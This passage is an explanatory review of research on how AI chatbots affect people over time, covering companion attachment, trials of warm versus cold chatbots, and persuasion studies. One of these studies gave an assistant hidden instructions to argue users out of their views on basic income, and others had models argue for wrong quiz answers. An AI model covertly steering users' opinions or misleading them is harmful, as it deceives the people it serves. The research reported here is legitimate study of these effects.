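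| Outcome | Warm minus cold | Over the month |
|---|---|---|
| How engaging | +7.4 | Gap shrank from 11 to 4 |
| How helpful | +0.2 | No clear change in the gap |
| Feeling understood | +10.3 | Fell for both, faster for warm |
| Sadness that the week's chats were over | +6.0 | Rose for both, faster for warm |
| Likelihood of seeking AI companionship | +5.8 | Compared at the end |
| Emotional health | 0.00 SD | Compared at the end |
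| Social health | +0.04 SD | Compared at the end |

In the first session, people rated the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones. By the twentieth, that lead had shrunk by more than 60%. Habituation to the warm versions explains only about half of the drop. Their ratings fell by 0.17 points per session, or about 3 points over the month, while ratings of the cold versions rose by 0.19 per session, or nearly 4 points. People grew to like the cold versions more, which is the primacy effect that product testers at Microsoft look for.

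Warmth made no difference to how helpful people found the chatbot, at the start or later. That steadiness suggests people had not simply become bored with rating things. (Personal conversations did come to seem less helpful than policy debates, so not every judgment of usefulness held still.)

The moderately warm version (+0.5) was the most engaging and produced the most attachment. The warmest version did worse, perhaps because its claims to human experience put people off. A developer who chose a personality from first-session ratings would overestimate warmth's long-run appeal nearly threefold.

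The attachment results are less clear-cut than the phrase "people liked it less but wanted it more" implies. The main measure was agreement with the statement "I feel sad that my conversations with the AI are finished this week". Most of the rise in agreement came in the last week, when the conversations were ending for good, so people were in effect answering a different question than in earlier weeks. The larger increase for warm versions is harder to dismiss, since everyone's conversations were ending, but the difference only just reached statistical significance.

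The researchers also tested behaviour. At the end, people could leave at once or spend unpaid time saying goodbye to their chatbot, and 44% said goodbye. The odds of saying goodbye were twice as high as in a separate study where people had talked to the chatbot only once. Warm and cold versions received similar numbers of goodbyes on average, partly because many people also said goodbye to the coldest version. Both the questionnaire and the behavioural test therefore showed an effect of a month's use, but only the questionnaire clearly showed an effect of warmth.

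A month of warmth from an AI made at most a very small difference to people's emotional or social health. The estimates are unusually precise, with 95% intervals of −0.05 to 0.05 standard deviations for emotional health and −0.02 to 0.10 for social health. People who discussed personal matters ended with slightly worse emotional health (by 0.06 standard deviations) than those who debated policy. Everyone in the trial used an AI, so these results don't show how they would have felt without one.

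### How influence can outlast enjoyment

Kirk and colleagues explain their results with a distinction from addiction research between liking an experience and wanting to repeat it. A smoker may barely enjoy the tenth cigarette of the day and still go out in the rain to smoke it. Ratings of enjoyment measure liking, so they can fall while wanting stays the same or grows.

Influence can also build up while the effect of each session shrinks. Suppose a first chat makes someone 1 point readier to take their problems to an AI, and each later chat adds 10% less than the one before. The twentieth chat adds only 0.14 points, but by then the total has reached 8.8. A researcher who looked only at the change from each chat might conclude that the influence had worn off, when the total was in fact near its maximum.

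Reliance, meaning how much people wanted the AI's help between sessions or acted on its advice, may have followed a similar pattern. People who talked about personal matters initially enjoyed the chats more than people who debated policy, but that difference faded. They also relied on the AI more, by 7.2 points in the first week, and this gap grew to 10.1 points by the fourth.

Kirk and colleagues also estimated a trend for each person. In 23% of participants, liking fell while sadness at parting rose, a pattern they call a signal of dependency. Both rose in the largest group, 45% of participants. They estimate one additional case of the dependency pattern for every 23 people given a warm chatbot instead of a cold one, and one for every 11 when the warm chatbot also discussed personal matters. These are small shifts on questionnaires, far short of a diagnosis, and the problem with the last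 week's question affects them too.

Researchers don't yet know whether any of these effects last after people stop using the chatbot. A single conversation with a warm chatbot had no clear effect on interest in AI companionship a month later, while a month of conversations raised it. But the researchers questioned the single-session group after a month without the chatbot and the month-long group on their last day with it. The difference could therefore come from the number of sessions, 20 versus one, or from how recent the last session was. Questioning the month-long group again after a month without the chatbot would settle which explanation is right.

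### Voice, text and Replika

The MIT Media Lab and OpenAI ran another four-week trial, in which 981 people exchanged more than 300,000 messages with a chatbot. The researchers randomly assigned participants to use text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice, and to have personal, non-personal or open-ended conversations. They measured loneliness, time with real people, emotional dependence and problematic use, and detected no significant effect of the assigned conditions on any of these. 404 Media quoted an earlier wording of the findings, in which some chatbot use "initially appeared beneficial in mitigating loneliness".

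People who chose to use the chatbot more had worse outcomes in every condition. News reports usually repeat this result, but the study can't show that heavy use caused the worse outcomes, because researchers randomly assigned only the voice and the topic, and participants decided how long to talk. Heavy use may have made people lonelier, or lonely people may have talked for longer. An experiment that assigned some people ten minutes a day and others an hour could separate these two explanations.

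Guingrich and Graziano assigned 183 people either to chat with Replika, a popular AI companion app, or to play word games without AI, for at least ten minutes a day over 21 days. Replika had no significant overall effect on loneliness, social health or relationships, but the study could have missed a modest benefit or harm. With about 90 people in each group, comparing final scores alone would give a margin of error of about 0.3 standard deviations either way, though adjusting for starting scores narrows it somewhat.

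Within the Replika group, people who wanted more social contact tended to see the chatbot as more humanlike, and those who saw it as more humanlike reported larger effects on their relationships. Guingrich and Graziano's belief that this is the mechanism by which companions influence social life goes beyond the evidence, because they did not vary how humanlike Replika seemed. Their main score for social impact measured distance from "no effect", so it counted help and harm alike. It also relied on people's own impressions, and someone inclined to see a mind in a chatbot may also be inclined to see effects of talking to it.

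### People who chose a companion

All the trials so far gave a chatbot to people who had signed up for a study. Some had used such chatbots before, and a third of Kirk and colleagues' participants had used AI for company or emotional support in the previous year. But none had chosen the companion they were given, and many would never have looked for one. The trials therefore show what happens when researchers introduce a companion into ordinary people's lives. People who seek one out may be lonelier, more hopeful about it and freer to stop when it bores them.

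Hwang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *How AI Companionship Develops*, recruited 110 people who already had AI companions and had them talk to a plain new chatbot once a week for four weeks. At first, participants saw the chatbot quite differently from their own companions, but their views of the two began to converge in the third week.

These people were already used to AI companions and only the particular chatbot was new to them, yet their first impressions still changed within weeks, so a single session would have given a misleading picture even of experienced users. The researchers suggest that weekly sessions with a study chatbot can substitute for data from real companions, which companies rarely share. That may hold for how people perceive a chatbot, but it is less certain for attachment, since nobody has months of shared history with a study chatbot. The study also had no group of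 newcomers, so it can't show whether they would have changed in the same way.

Researchers have mostly used surveys to study companions that people chose. Folk and Dunn surveyed more than 2,000 adults in four countries four times over a year. In *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, they report that when people used chatbots more for company, they later felt more emotionally isolated, as measured by a single question. Chatbot use did not significantly predict later changes in a broader measure of social connection, but feeling less connected did predict more chatbot use. Folk told 404 Media that the effect on isolation was small and warned against calling the pattern a spiral, because other events in people's lives could drive both chatbot use and isolation.

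In *Living with AI Companions*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, an app on which people talk with invented characters, and reached 439 of them again about a year later. People who used the app more at the start tended to use it more a year later, and those who used it heavily at the second survey reported lower well-being. The estimated link from early use through continued use to later well-being was tiny, at 0.02 to 0.03 standard deviations. Early use had no significant direct link with later well-being.

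Every participant had used the app for over a month before the first survey, and half had used it for more than a year, so the early novelty had probably worn off. This also means the survey missed any effects of the first weeks, as well as people who tried the app and quickly gave up.

The study lost 743 people, 63% of its sample, mostly because about 60% of the original group had stopped using Prolific, the website through which the researchers recruited them. That explains roughly 700 of the losses, so nearly everyone the researchers could still contact took part again. Leaving a survey website is a less worrying reason for loss than unhappiness with a companion, but the loss wasn't random. People who used the chatbots most intensively at the start were less likely to return, as were those with higher well-being.

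Zhang and colleagues adjusted for this with a method devised by the economist James Heckman. They first estimated each person's chance of returning from their answers in the first survey and their record on Prolific. Then they added a correction term to the main analysis:

correction = φ(z) ÷ Φ(z)

Here Φ(z) is the chance of returning, expressed as an area under the bell curve, and φ(z) is the height of the curve at the same point. Someone with a 90% chance of returning gets a correction of about 0.2, and someone with a 37% chance gets about 1.0. The idea is that people who returned despite a low chance of doing so probably differ from others in ways nobody measured. If those differences are related to well-being, the correction accounts for their influence, so the analysis does not attribute it to chatbot use.

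The method works best with a variable that affects whether people return but has no separate connection with their well-being. The main candidate is the number of tasks a person had completed on Prolific, which strongly predicted who returned. But people who spend many hours on paid surveys may do so because they are out of work or stuck at home, which could also affect their well-being. The correction would then be wrong by an amount that can't be determined from the data. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the method cannot remove all the bias.

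Even if every user had returned for the second survey, the associations would be weaker causal evidence than a trial. Zhang and colleagues suggest that companions displace time with other people, which in turn lowers well-being. But they measured time with people only in the second survey, at the same time as the chatbot use and well-being it was supposed to link. Someone who became depressed during the year might see friends less, talk to a chatbot more and report lower well-being, even if the chatbot did no harm. Adjusting for well-being a year earlier does not account for depression that began afterwards. In a trial, random assignment spreads such cases across the groups.

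The researchers recorded chatbot use as zero for the 108 people who had stopped, which would be wrong for anyone who had moved to another app. Leaving these people out gave similar results.

A trial among existing users would combine random assignment with companions that people had chosen themselves. Researchers could pay a random half of the users to stop for two months, as others have done with social media. Early results would mostly reflect the loss of something familiar, so the useful comparison would come later, once people had found other ways to spend their evenings. If those who stopped were then seeing more of their friends than those who carried on, that would be evidence that companions had been displacing time with friends.

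## Whether persuasion lasts and occurs in ordinary use

*Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, by Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, combines random assignment with something close to everyday use. Over the summer of 2026, 3,160 people used an AI assistant, and a randomly chosen group had a version with hidden instructions to argue with them. In most persuasion experiments, researchers arrange the conversation and measure opinions minutes later, so the results don't show how often such conversations happen when nobody arranges them, or how much of the effect remains months afterwards.

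### Eight weeks of covert argument

The researchers built an assistant resembling ChatGPT and emailed registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota. For four weeks, participants were paid to use it for tasks such as planning trips and checking political claims. Their average trust in it rose slightly, from 3.27 to 3.42 on a five-point scale. Chance then divided them into three groups:

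- For 1,422 people, the assistant received hidden instructions to argue against their own view of universal basic income, a policy of regular cash payments to everyone.
- Another 1,106 people kept the ordinary assistant.
- The other 632 also kept the ordinary assistant, but had one openly persuasive conversation about basic income at the end.

The assistant had hidden instructions to raise basic income only when a conversation had a natural opening, at most once per conversation, and in a sentence or two. Someone asking about job losses might read in passing that regular payments would help, or that they would cost too much. Participants earned $4 for each week in which they held at least ten conversations on any subject. After eight weeks, they answered three questions about basic income, had a short chat inside the survey and answered the questions again. In that chat, the 632 read arguments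 against their views, and everyone else talked about autumn.

Eight weeks of covert argument moved opinion towards the assistant's side by 0.034 standard deviations (95% interval 0 to 0.069), while one overt conversation moved it by 0.36 (0.31 to 0.41). In a hypothetical vote on paying every adult citizen $1,500 a month, these effects would shift the result by about 1 and 21 percentage points, respectively.

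The covert effect is statistically significant only in a one-sided test, which checks for a change in one direction. The researchers registered that test in advance, so using it was fair, but the evidence that covert argument had any effect is weak. There is much stronger evidence that any effect was small, because the interval excludes values above 0.07. The weekly surveys also showed no detectable effect in any week and no clear growth over time.

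### Why rarity is only part of the explanation

Participants seldom raised topics that let the assistant bring up basic income. After five weeks, it had mentioned basic income to only a third of the covert group. The researchers then added an economic news story to everyone's daily digest and suggested economic topics on the home page, and the share reached 60% by the end. They estimate that reaching 60% without those additions would have taken 11 more weeks.

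They had chosen basic income partly because it comes up easily. Everyday questions about money and work made up 4.5% of conversations on the platform, while abortion made up 0.04%. They also cite an analysis by Anthropic, Claude's developer, in which only about 0.5% of American conversations from the last week of September 2026 concerned elections or voting, although the midterms were weeks away.

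Even when the assistant mentioned basic income, it did not always argue its assigned side. It often hedged, especially when it was supposed to oppose the policy. Among people who answered the final survey, the hidden instructions raised the share who had met at least one argument for the assigned side by 51 percentage points. Dividing by that difference, as with labels that many readers overlook, gives the effect on the people whom the instructions caused to meet an argument:

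effect among people reached = 0.034 ÷ 0.51 ≈ 0.07

The division assumes that the instructions worked only through conversations that argued the assigned side. If hedged mentions also moved people toward that side, 0.07 is too high. The 95% interval for that estimate runs from zero to 0.14, so even its upper end is well below 0.36. The rarity of conversations that argued the assigned side explains a factor of about two in the tenfold gap, leaving a factor of about five unexplained by rarity.

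Part of that remainder probably comes from how little the assistant wrote about the policy. The sentences naming basic income typically totalled 54 words in a covert conversation, compared with 212 in the overt chat. The researchers also checked whether more exposure had more effect. The third of participants whose earlier conversations suggested the most openings went on to have 1.87 persuasive conversations on average, compared with 0.78 for the bottom third, but they moved no further. However, a study of this size could easily miss the difference that would be expected if the effect grew in proportion to the number of conversations, since the top third would have moved by about 0.05 and the bottom third by about 0.02.

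Timing also matters, because the researchers measured the overt effect straight after the chat, while a covert remark could be weeks old by the final survey. About a quarter of respondents had a conversation with an opening for such a remark in the day before they answered. For them, the same division gives 0.14, twice the overall figure. This group was not randomly selected, so the comparison is only suggestive, but it is consistent with people soon forgetting a passing remark.

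An earlier test on the platform supports both explanations. In the third week, the researchers paid participants to discuss social media with the assistant. Half got a version with hidden instructions to argue that social media is good for mental health, and half got a balanced version. Opinion moved by 0.17 standard deviations, so covert instructions could persuade people when the conversation was specifically about the subject. The effect fell to 0.10 three weeks later and to 0.03 after about nine weeks, when it was no longer distinguishable from zero.

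Nobody knows how quickly the 0.36 effect would have faded. The researchers had planned another survey four weeks after the last one, but cancelled it because the covert effect was so small. The tenfold gap is therefore between a fresh effect and one that had probably partly faded.

A company could instruct its assistant to argue harder or more often, but users might notice. Even with these restrained instructions, the covert group rated its assistant as more biased than the group with the ordinary assistant did (by 0.12 standard deviations) and was less inclined to keep using it (by 0.11 standard deviations).

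### What the overt conversation reveals about novelty

Before the overt conversation, participants had used a chatbot for about twelve weeks, usually several times a week. The conversation still moved them by 0.36 standard deviations, so unfamiliarity with chatbots cannot explain the size of the effect. This is some of the best evidence that AI persuasion does not depend on people being new to AI.

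Other kinds of novelty remain possible. These people were used to an assistant that helped them, so a chatbot that tried to change their minds may have been new to them. The survey setting may also have contributed, because it gave people a reason to read every reply and asked for their opinion immediately before and after. Having the other groups chat about autumn controls for the novelty of chatting inside a survey, but not for the novelty of a chatbot arguing with them.

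Before launching the platform, the researchers tried the same kind of conversation on 1,000 people recruited through Prolific. It moved opinion by 0.56 standard deviations with one AI model and 0.82 with another. The smaller effect of 0.36 among voters after three months can't be attributed to familiarity, because the two samples differ in too many other ways. The Prolific participants take surveys for money, while the voters had answered an email and then spent weeks answering questions about basic income, which may have settled their views. Many of the Prolific participants also probably used chatbots already, so they were not a sample of newcomers. Measuring habituation would require inviting new voters from the same electoral lists to have the same conversation in the same week.

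### AI against expert persuaders

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) has the longest follow-up of overt AI persuasion. It is a newer version of the comparison with canvassers and champion debaters. In three of its four studies, people recruited through Prolific discussed one of ten UK policies by text, typically for 14 minutes, with a human or an AI that argued for a set position. The table shows how far human persuaders moved agreement on a 100-point scale, compared with a neutral chat with ChatGPT, and how much further the AI moved it.

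| Human persuaders | Their effect | AI's lead |
|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |

The expert debaters, who included four world champions, had good reason to try hard. They chose the policies, spent about eight paid hours preparing and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. For the coaching, 43 of them practised against the AI and looked up what it would have written at any point in their old conversations. They became 1.0 point more persuasive, which could easily be due to chance.

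Slowing the AI down and shortening its replies made much more difference. It normally wrote 294 words per reply in under a second, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about 95 seconds. When the researchers held it to roughly the debaters' length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared (0.0 points, with an interval from −1.7 to 1.6).

The limits also cut the AI's factual claims per conversation from about 37 to 12. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasiveness, compared with 75% for accurate claims alone. The researchers conclude that the AI's advantage probably came from the amount of information it supplied, whether or not the information was true.

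The experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the number of claims, because the limits also changed the length and speed of replies. An instant 300-word reply may be the most novel part of arguing with a machine, so slowing the AI could have removed some novelty along with the information. Two results favour the information explanation. Human persuaders who made more claims were also more persuasive, and their arguments involved no new technology. The limits also lowered people's ratings of the arguments and of how much they had learned by about 12 points each, but lowered their enjoyment by only 6. If the limits had worked mainly by making the experience less exciting, enjoyment would probably have fallen at least as much.

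The researchers did not tell people whether their partner was a human or an AI, or ask which they thought it was. Many probably guessed from the speed of the replies. The unlabelled AI's lead was therefore measured among people with an unknown mix of beliefs about their partner. Aversion to AI probably did not affect the lead much, because the slowed AI seemed 7.5 points more human yet persuaded people less. This is consistent with the label experiments, in which believing that a message came from AI made little difference.

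In the fourth study, people could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. The AI increased the average gift by 21 pence compared with a neutral chat. Canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for seven years increased it by 7 pence.

### Ten months later

In September 2026, the researchers invited everyone back. About two-thirds of those who had discussed policies answered again, typically ten months after the conversation. In the conversations covered by this follow-up, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 (95% interval 0.4 to 3.3), and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 points to 0.4, which could be zero.

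The AI had kept 14% of its effect and the humans 5% of theirs, but both intervals reach about 26%, so these shares are too uncertain to show that AI persuasion lasts better. There is firmer evidence that people who had talked with the AI were still closer to its position than those who had talked with a human, by 1.5 points (0.5 to 2.4). The follow-up was not preregistered, but people in both groups returned at similar rates. In the donation study, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new gift four and a half months later.

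Hackenburg and colleagues argue that people who merely wanted to please the researchers would not still hold the new opinion months later. This is a good reason to think the 1.9 points that remained reflect a real change of mind, but it doesn't apply to the 11 points that disappeared, some of which may never have reflected one.

A campaign's gain depends on how many voters it reaches and how long the effect lasts. Suppose 5% of voters each have one conversation like these. The average opinion of all voters would shift by 0.05 × 12.9, or about 0.6 points, immediately afterwards. Ten months later, the remaining shift would be 0.05 × 1.9, or about 0.1 points. A campaign would therefore gain most by holding the conversations shortly before the vote, but to gain much it would still need far more people to take part than usually discuss politics with a chatbot.

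### Why a lasting effect can still depend on novelty

The 11 points could have been lost even if novelty had not produced them, because people forget facts, hear the other side and drift back to their friends' views. The same happens to opinions formed from leaflets and lectures. Novelty may also have contributed to the 1.9 points that remained.

Someone might listen to an argument about rail fares only because talking with a machine is exciting, learn that a scheme costs less than they thought, and keep the new opinion for years after the excitement has worn off. Someone else might be convinced by a sound argument from a chatbot they use every day and forget it within months.

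To separate novelty from persistence, researchers would have to vary how familiar people are with AI persuasion before the conversation, then survey them immediately afterward and again months later. Suppose newcomers move by 12 points at first and experienced users by 8. If both groups have 2 points left after ten months, the extra 4 points from novelty were temporary. If newcomers have 3 left and experienced users 2, a quarter of the novelty effect remains, the same share as for the rest of the effect. Hackenburg and colleagues did not vary familiarity, so their follow-up fits either pattern.

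### Shorter follow-ups

Hackenburg and colleagues (2025) tested different ways of making chatbots persuasive and found that 36% to 42% of the effect of talking with GPT-4o remained after one month. Together with the social media test and the ten-month survey, this suggests that most of the effect fades within a few months and a small part may last much longer. But the studies differed in topics, models and participants, so their results can't be combined into one forgetting curve.

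Some studies report no fading. *General Intellectual Humility Is Malleable Through AI-Mediated Reflective Dialogue* (2026) tested whether a conversation with an AI affects people's readiness to accept that they may be wrong. Across 400 participants, the effect was 0.187 both immediately after the conversation and 14 days later. However, the 95% interval for the difference runs from −0.09 to 0.09, so the effect could have shrunk by nearly half without the researchers detecting it.

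In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) make the stronger claim that an effect grew. They had 53 young adults in Hong Kong rate how immoral various acts were, such as a manager promoting a relative who performs badly, on a nine-point scale. Participants then discussed four of the acts with a chatbot, which argued for leniency if they had rated the act above the midpoint of 5 and for strictness if they had rated it below.

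| | Before | Just after | Two weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot argued for leniency (47 people) | 7.48 | 6.98 | 6.81 |
| Chatbot argued for strictness (26 people) | 3.19 | 4.44 | 4.67 |

The ratings moved slightly further in the chatbot's direction over the two weeks, but neither change was statistically significant. The results are therefore consistent with an effect that lasts, but they give little evidence that it grows.

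The design also creates a risk of mistaking chance for persuasion. An unusually high or low rating is often partly an accident of mood or wording, and the same person will tend to give a more moderate one next time, an effect called regression to the mean. Because the chatbot always argued towards the middle of the scale, this drift would look like persuasion, and it would still be there two weeks later. Ratings of acts that participants had discussed with a neutral chatbot stayed steady on average, but that average mixed high and low ratings, whose drifts would cancel out. Teng and colleagues report that further analyses ruled out regression to the mean. Choosing the direction of the argument at random would be a more direct safeguard.

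They also suggest that AI may influence people more durably than other people do, because earlier research found that conformity to a group fades within about three days. But their study did not include human persuaders for comparison. The ten-month follow-up did include them, and it could not show that the AI kept a larger share of its effect than the humans did.

### Persuading the same people repeatedly

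*When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (Liu, Salvi and colleagues, 2025) reports a pattern that looks like habituation. People took a ten-question quiz, with rewards for correct answers, while a partner tried to persuade them to choose the right or the wrong answer. They knew that the partner might be a human or an AI. On the first question, the AI model Claude 3.5 Sonnet succeeded about 13 percentage points more often than human persuaders did. Its success rate then fell by about 1 point per question, while the humans' stayed level, so its lead had shrunk to about 4 points by the tenth. In a second experiment, the success rate of another model, DeepSeek v3, fell by 0.8 points per question.

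Most of the decline came when the AI argued for wrong answers. In those cases, Claude's success dropped by 1.6 points per question, compared with 0.45 when it argued for right ones, and the smaller drop could be due to chance. People also became less compliant after the AI had argued for a wrong answer and they had stayed at least 80% confident in the right one. They had apparently learned that this partner was unreliable, which is different from growing used to AI. Liu and colleagues also found that the models repeated rhetorical patterns more than humans did, so this repetition may explain some of the decline.

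In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026), students discussed five hard reasoning questions with an AI that was always right, right half the time or always wrong. Their reliance on the AI started high and fell only when they saw evidence of mistakes. When the researchers revealed the correct answer after each conversation, students followed the reliable AI 67% of the time and the unreliable one 21%. Without that feedback, the reliable AI persuaded them 38% of the time and the unreliable one 48%.

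Repetition alone therefore did little to protect these students, at least over five conversations in one sitting. The quiz takers in the earlier experiments may have noticed errors more easily because they knew more of the answers. Political arguments rarely have a known correct answer, so experience with a misleading chatbot may not make voters much warier of it.

Over longer periods, people may keep accepting an AI's corrections without getting better at judging for themselves. In *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation but Build No Lasting Discernment*, Rani, Danry and colleagues (2025) had 67 people judge whether news items were real or fake over a month. Discussing an item with the AI improved their accuracy by 21% on average. But when they judged new items without help, their accuracy was 15.3% lower in week four than at the start. Everyone used the AI, so the study can't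 show whether their unaided accuracy would have fallen anyway, for instance because they had grown tired of the task.

A larger dataset, *Talk2AI* (Carrillo, Taietta and colleagues, 2026), shows how hard it is to interpret weekly measurements of persuasion. Once a week for four weeks, 770 Italian adults discussed climate change, health misinformation or anxiety about mathematics with the same AI model. After each session, they rated how much it had changed their opinion. These 770 were all that remained of the 2,644 people who registered, and nobody was assigned to a neutral conversation for comparison. Even without those problems, a lower rating in week four could mean that the person had grown harder to persuade or that the first three conversations had already persuaded them.

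## Measuring influence on culture as attitudes to AI change

Researchers could know exactly how AI affects an individual reader, writer or listener and still not know how it affects literature or music. Culture forms over years as people copy, recommend and react against each other's work, and experiments on individuals leave out most of this process.

Averages across individuals can miss a loss of variety, because variety is a property of a whole collection of work. In *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity of novel content*, Doshi and Hauser (2024) let some short-story writers take ideas from a language model. These writers' stories were better individually but more alike as a group. If 100 writers each improve a story by adding the same twist, the average rating rises even though the collection becomes repetitive.

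Audiences, creators and AI systems also change in response to one another. Readers may tire of a phrase that chatbots overuse, writers may then avoid it, and developers may train the next model to use it less. An experiment usually varies one of these and holds the others fixed, so its result can go out of date when the others change.

### When nobody is left unexposed

Comparing people who use AI with people who don't becomes less informative as AI spreads, because non-users also encounter its output. Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, analysed 5.1 million web pages and estimated that about 24% contained AI-generated or AI-edited text in August 2026, up from almost none before 2022. At that rate, someone who read ten random pages would have about a 94% chance of encountering some AI text.

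If the effect of AI grows in proportion to exposure, the comparison gives

measured gap = (1 − c) × effect of a user's exposure

where c is the non-users' exposure as a fraction of the users'. Suppose that AI shifts users' writing style by 10 points in 2024, and non-users get a tenth of the same exposure second-hand. The gap is 9 points. By 2030 the effect on users has grown to 15 points, but non-users get 70% of the exposure through websites, colleagues and advertisements, so the gap is 4.5. Researchers would report that AI's influence had halved, although it had grown by half.

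The remaining non-users are increasingly likely to be people who avoid AI on principle, and they may write differently for reasons other than not using it. Randomly giving some people more access to AI than others still allows a fair comparison, but it measures the effect of extra access in a world where AI is already common.

Researchers can partly address the problem by repeating one experiment over several years, comparing what people say with what they do, tracking changes in language against records from before ChatGPT's release in November 2022, or taking AI away and seeing which effects remain.

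### Repeating the same experiment

The simplest way to track AI aversion is to show the same texts with the same labels to new participants every year, since people who took part before may remember the texts. The creative-writing experiments of 2023 and 2024 did not do this, and according to Michigan Ross, the researchers consider it an open question whether the penalty for AI-labeled writing will persist, shrink or reverse.

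*Reduced AI Acceptance After the Generative AI Boom* (Baumann, Urman and colleagues, 2025) compares two Swiss surveys that asked the same questions, one of 1,514 adults in early 2022 and one of 1,488 other adults in mid-2023. Both groups read the same definition of AI, then judged seven uses of it, including approving loans, diagnosing patients and releasing prisoners. The share of "not acceptable at all" answers rose from 23.9% to 30.1%, and the share saying that only humans should make such decisions rose from 18.0% to 25.5%.

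Acceptance fell as familiarity spread. By the second survey, 96% of respondents had heard of ChatGPT and 45% had tried it. This doesn't fit the expectation that aversion will fade as AI becomes ordinary. But the survey can't show that ChatGPT caused the fall, because other events in those 17 months could also have affected opinion. It also measured opinions about hypothetical decisions, not reactions to anything labeled as AI, and people who object to AI in prisons may not mind it in a short story.

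Attitudes to AI in music have become more negative recently. Michigan Public's *AI music is flooding streaming platforms* (2026) describes research by the analytics company Luminate, in which net interest in the use of AI to make music fell from −13% in May 2025 to −20% in November. The decline was especially marked among young listeners. Two surveys six months apart are a short series, but they give some reason not to assume that acceptance will grow because younger people penalize AI art less.

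### A penalty that falls from 8 points to 5

Suppose researchers run the full experiment. In 2026 they show 2,800 people AI-written stories, half with a notice that an AI wrote them and half without. The notice lowers ratings by 8 points out of 100. In 2029 they repeat the study with 2,800 new people, and the notice lowers ratings by 5 points.

If individual ratings have a standard deviation of 20 points, the 95% interval for the 3-point fall runs from about 1 to 5, so chance is an unlikely explanation. With 400 people in each group instead of 1,400, the interval would include zero. People may mind AI less, but there are at least four other possible explanations for the fall, and each needs its own comparison.

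| Possible cause | Comparison to add | Result if this caused the whole fall |
|---|---|---|
| Habituation: people react less after reading many AI stories | Newcomers and experienced readers in 2029, with chance deciding who started earlier | Newcomers still show a penalty of 8 |
| Better content: the 2029 stories came from a newer model | The 2026 stories, shown again in 2029 beside the new ones | The old stories still lose 8 points and the new ones lose 5 |
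| A different sample: the 2029 group was younger | The penalty within each age group, reweighted to the ages of 2026 | The reweighted penalty is 8 |
| Labels that tell people nothing new | Separate groups in both years who guess the source of the unlabelled stories | More people already suspect AI in 2029, and the effect of believing it is unchanged |

The change of sample is the easiest to check. Suppose that in both years, readers over 40 rate the labelled stories 12 points lower and younger readers rate them 2 points lower. If 60% of the first sample were over 40, the average penalty was 0.6 × 12 + 0.4 × 2 = 8 points. If only 30% of the second sample were, it was 0.3 × 12 + 0.7 × 2 = 5 points, even though neither age group's reaction changed. Reweighting the samples to the same age mix would remove this difference, but reweighting works only for traits that the researchers recorded, so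 they should also recruit in the same way each time.

An AI label's measured effect can be misleading because it can shrink as the label becomes less informative, even if readers' attitudes to AI stories stay the same. Suppose that believing a story came from AI always lowers a reader's rating of it by 10 points. In 2026, 20% of readers believe a story came from AI without a label and everyone believes the label, so the label changes the minds of the other 80% and lowers the average rating by 0.8 × 10 = 8 points. By 2029, half of readers believe it without a label, so the label lowers the average rating by 0.5 × 10 = 5 points.

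In this case aversion is as strong as ever and affects more of what people read. If a story that everyone believed was written by a human would score 64, the labelled stories score 54 in both years, while the unlabelled ones drop from 62 to 59. Reporting only the difference between labelled and unlabelled stories would hide that drop, so researchers should publish both averages.

Habituation is the hardest of the four to test in 2029, because few newcomers to AI writing will be left. Researchers who want staggered starts need to begin while some people still have little experience of it. Reusing old stories also has a drawback. Readers may recognise the habits of a 2026 model more easily by then, so researchers need to check beliefs about the old and new stories separately. If newcomers also show the smaller penalty, with the same stories, a similar mix of people and no rise in suspicion,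 a period change in attitudes becomes the best explanation.

### What people say and what they do

Attitudes matter less to culture if people ignore them when choosing what to read or hear. Abel and Johnson (2025), in *AI Bias for Creative Writing*, had 654 people assess a short story labelled as human-written or AI-generated, and measured how much money they would give up, and how much work they would do, to finish it. The AI label lowered people's assessments but made no detectable difference to how long they spent reading or how much money or work they would give to finish the story.

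An experiment of this size could easily miss a difference of less than about 0.2 standard deviations, roughly the size of many label effects on ratings. Abel and Johnson's measure is also better suited to studying whether people finish stories than which stories they choose, because someone who has begun a story may pay to learn how it ends yet never pick up another with the same label.

Music research shows how much results depend on which behaviour is measured. University of Dayton's *Listeners say they hate AI music — until they press play* (2026) describes three studies in which 88% of people said they preferred human-made music. After a minute of listening, they rated a song as highly with an AI label as with a human one, but remained 15–25% less willing to endorse AI music. A song that people enjoy alone but won't recommend may spread slowly even if they rate it highly.

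The results also differ between kinds of music. ProMarket's *Consumers Prefer AI Music Until They're Told It's AI* (2026) reports that disclosure did not lower ratings of electronic dance music in one study, but reduced listeners' desire to hear the songs again in a later study that added pop.

### Uploads, attention and influence

Streaming services record behaviour on a much larger scale. *AI music toggle lets users filter content* (Wendel, 2026) reports that Deezer receives nearly 90,000 fully AI-generated tracks a day, more than half of all uploads on peak days. These tracks get only 1–3% of streams, and up to 85% of those streams were fraudulent in 2025, meaning they were attempts to collect royalties rather than plays by listeners. Across Deezer's whole catalogue, 8% of streams were fraudulent, according to Deezer's *AI music has surpassed 50% of new music uploads* (2026).

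Combining the figures gives a rough estimate of genuine listening. If 85% of AI streams are fake, real people account for the other 15%, or 0.15–0.45% of all streams on the service.

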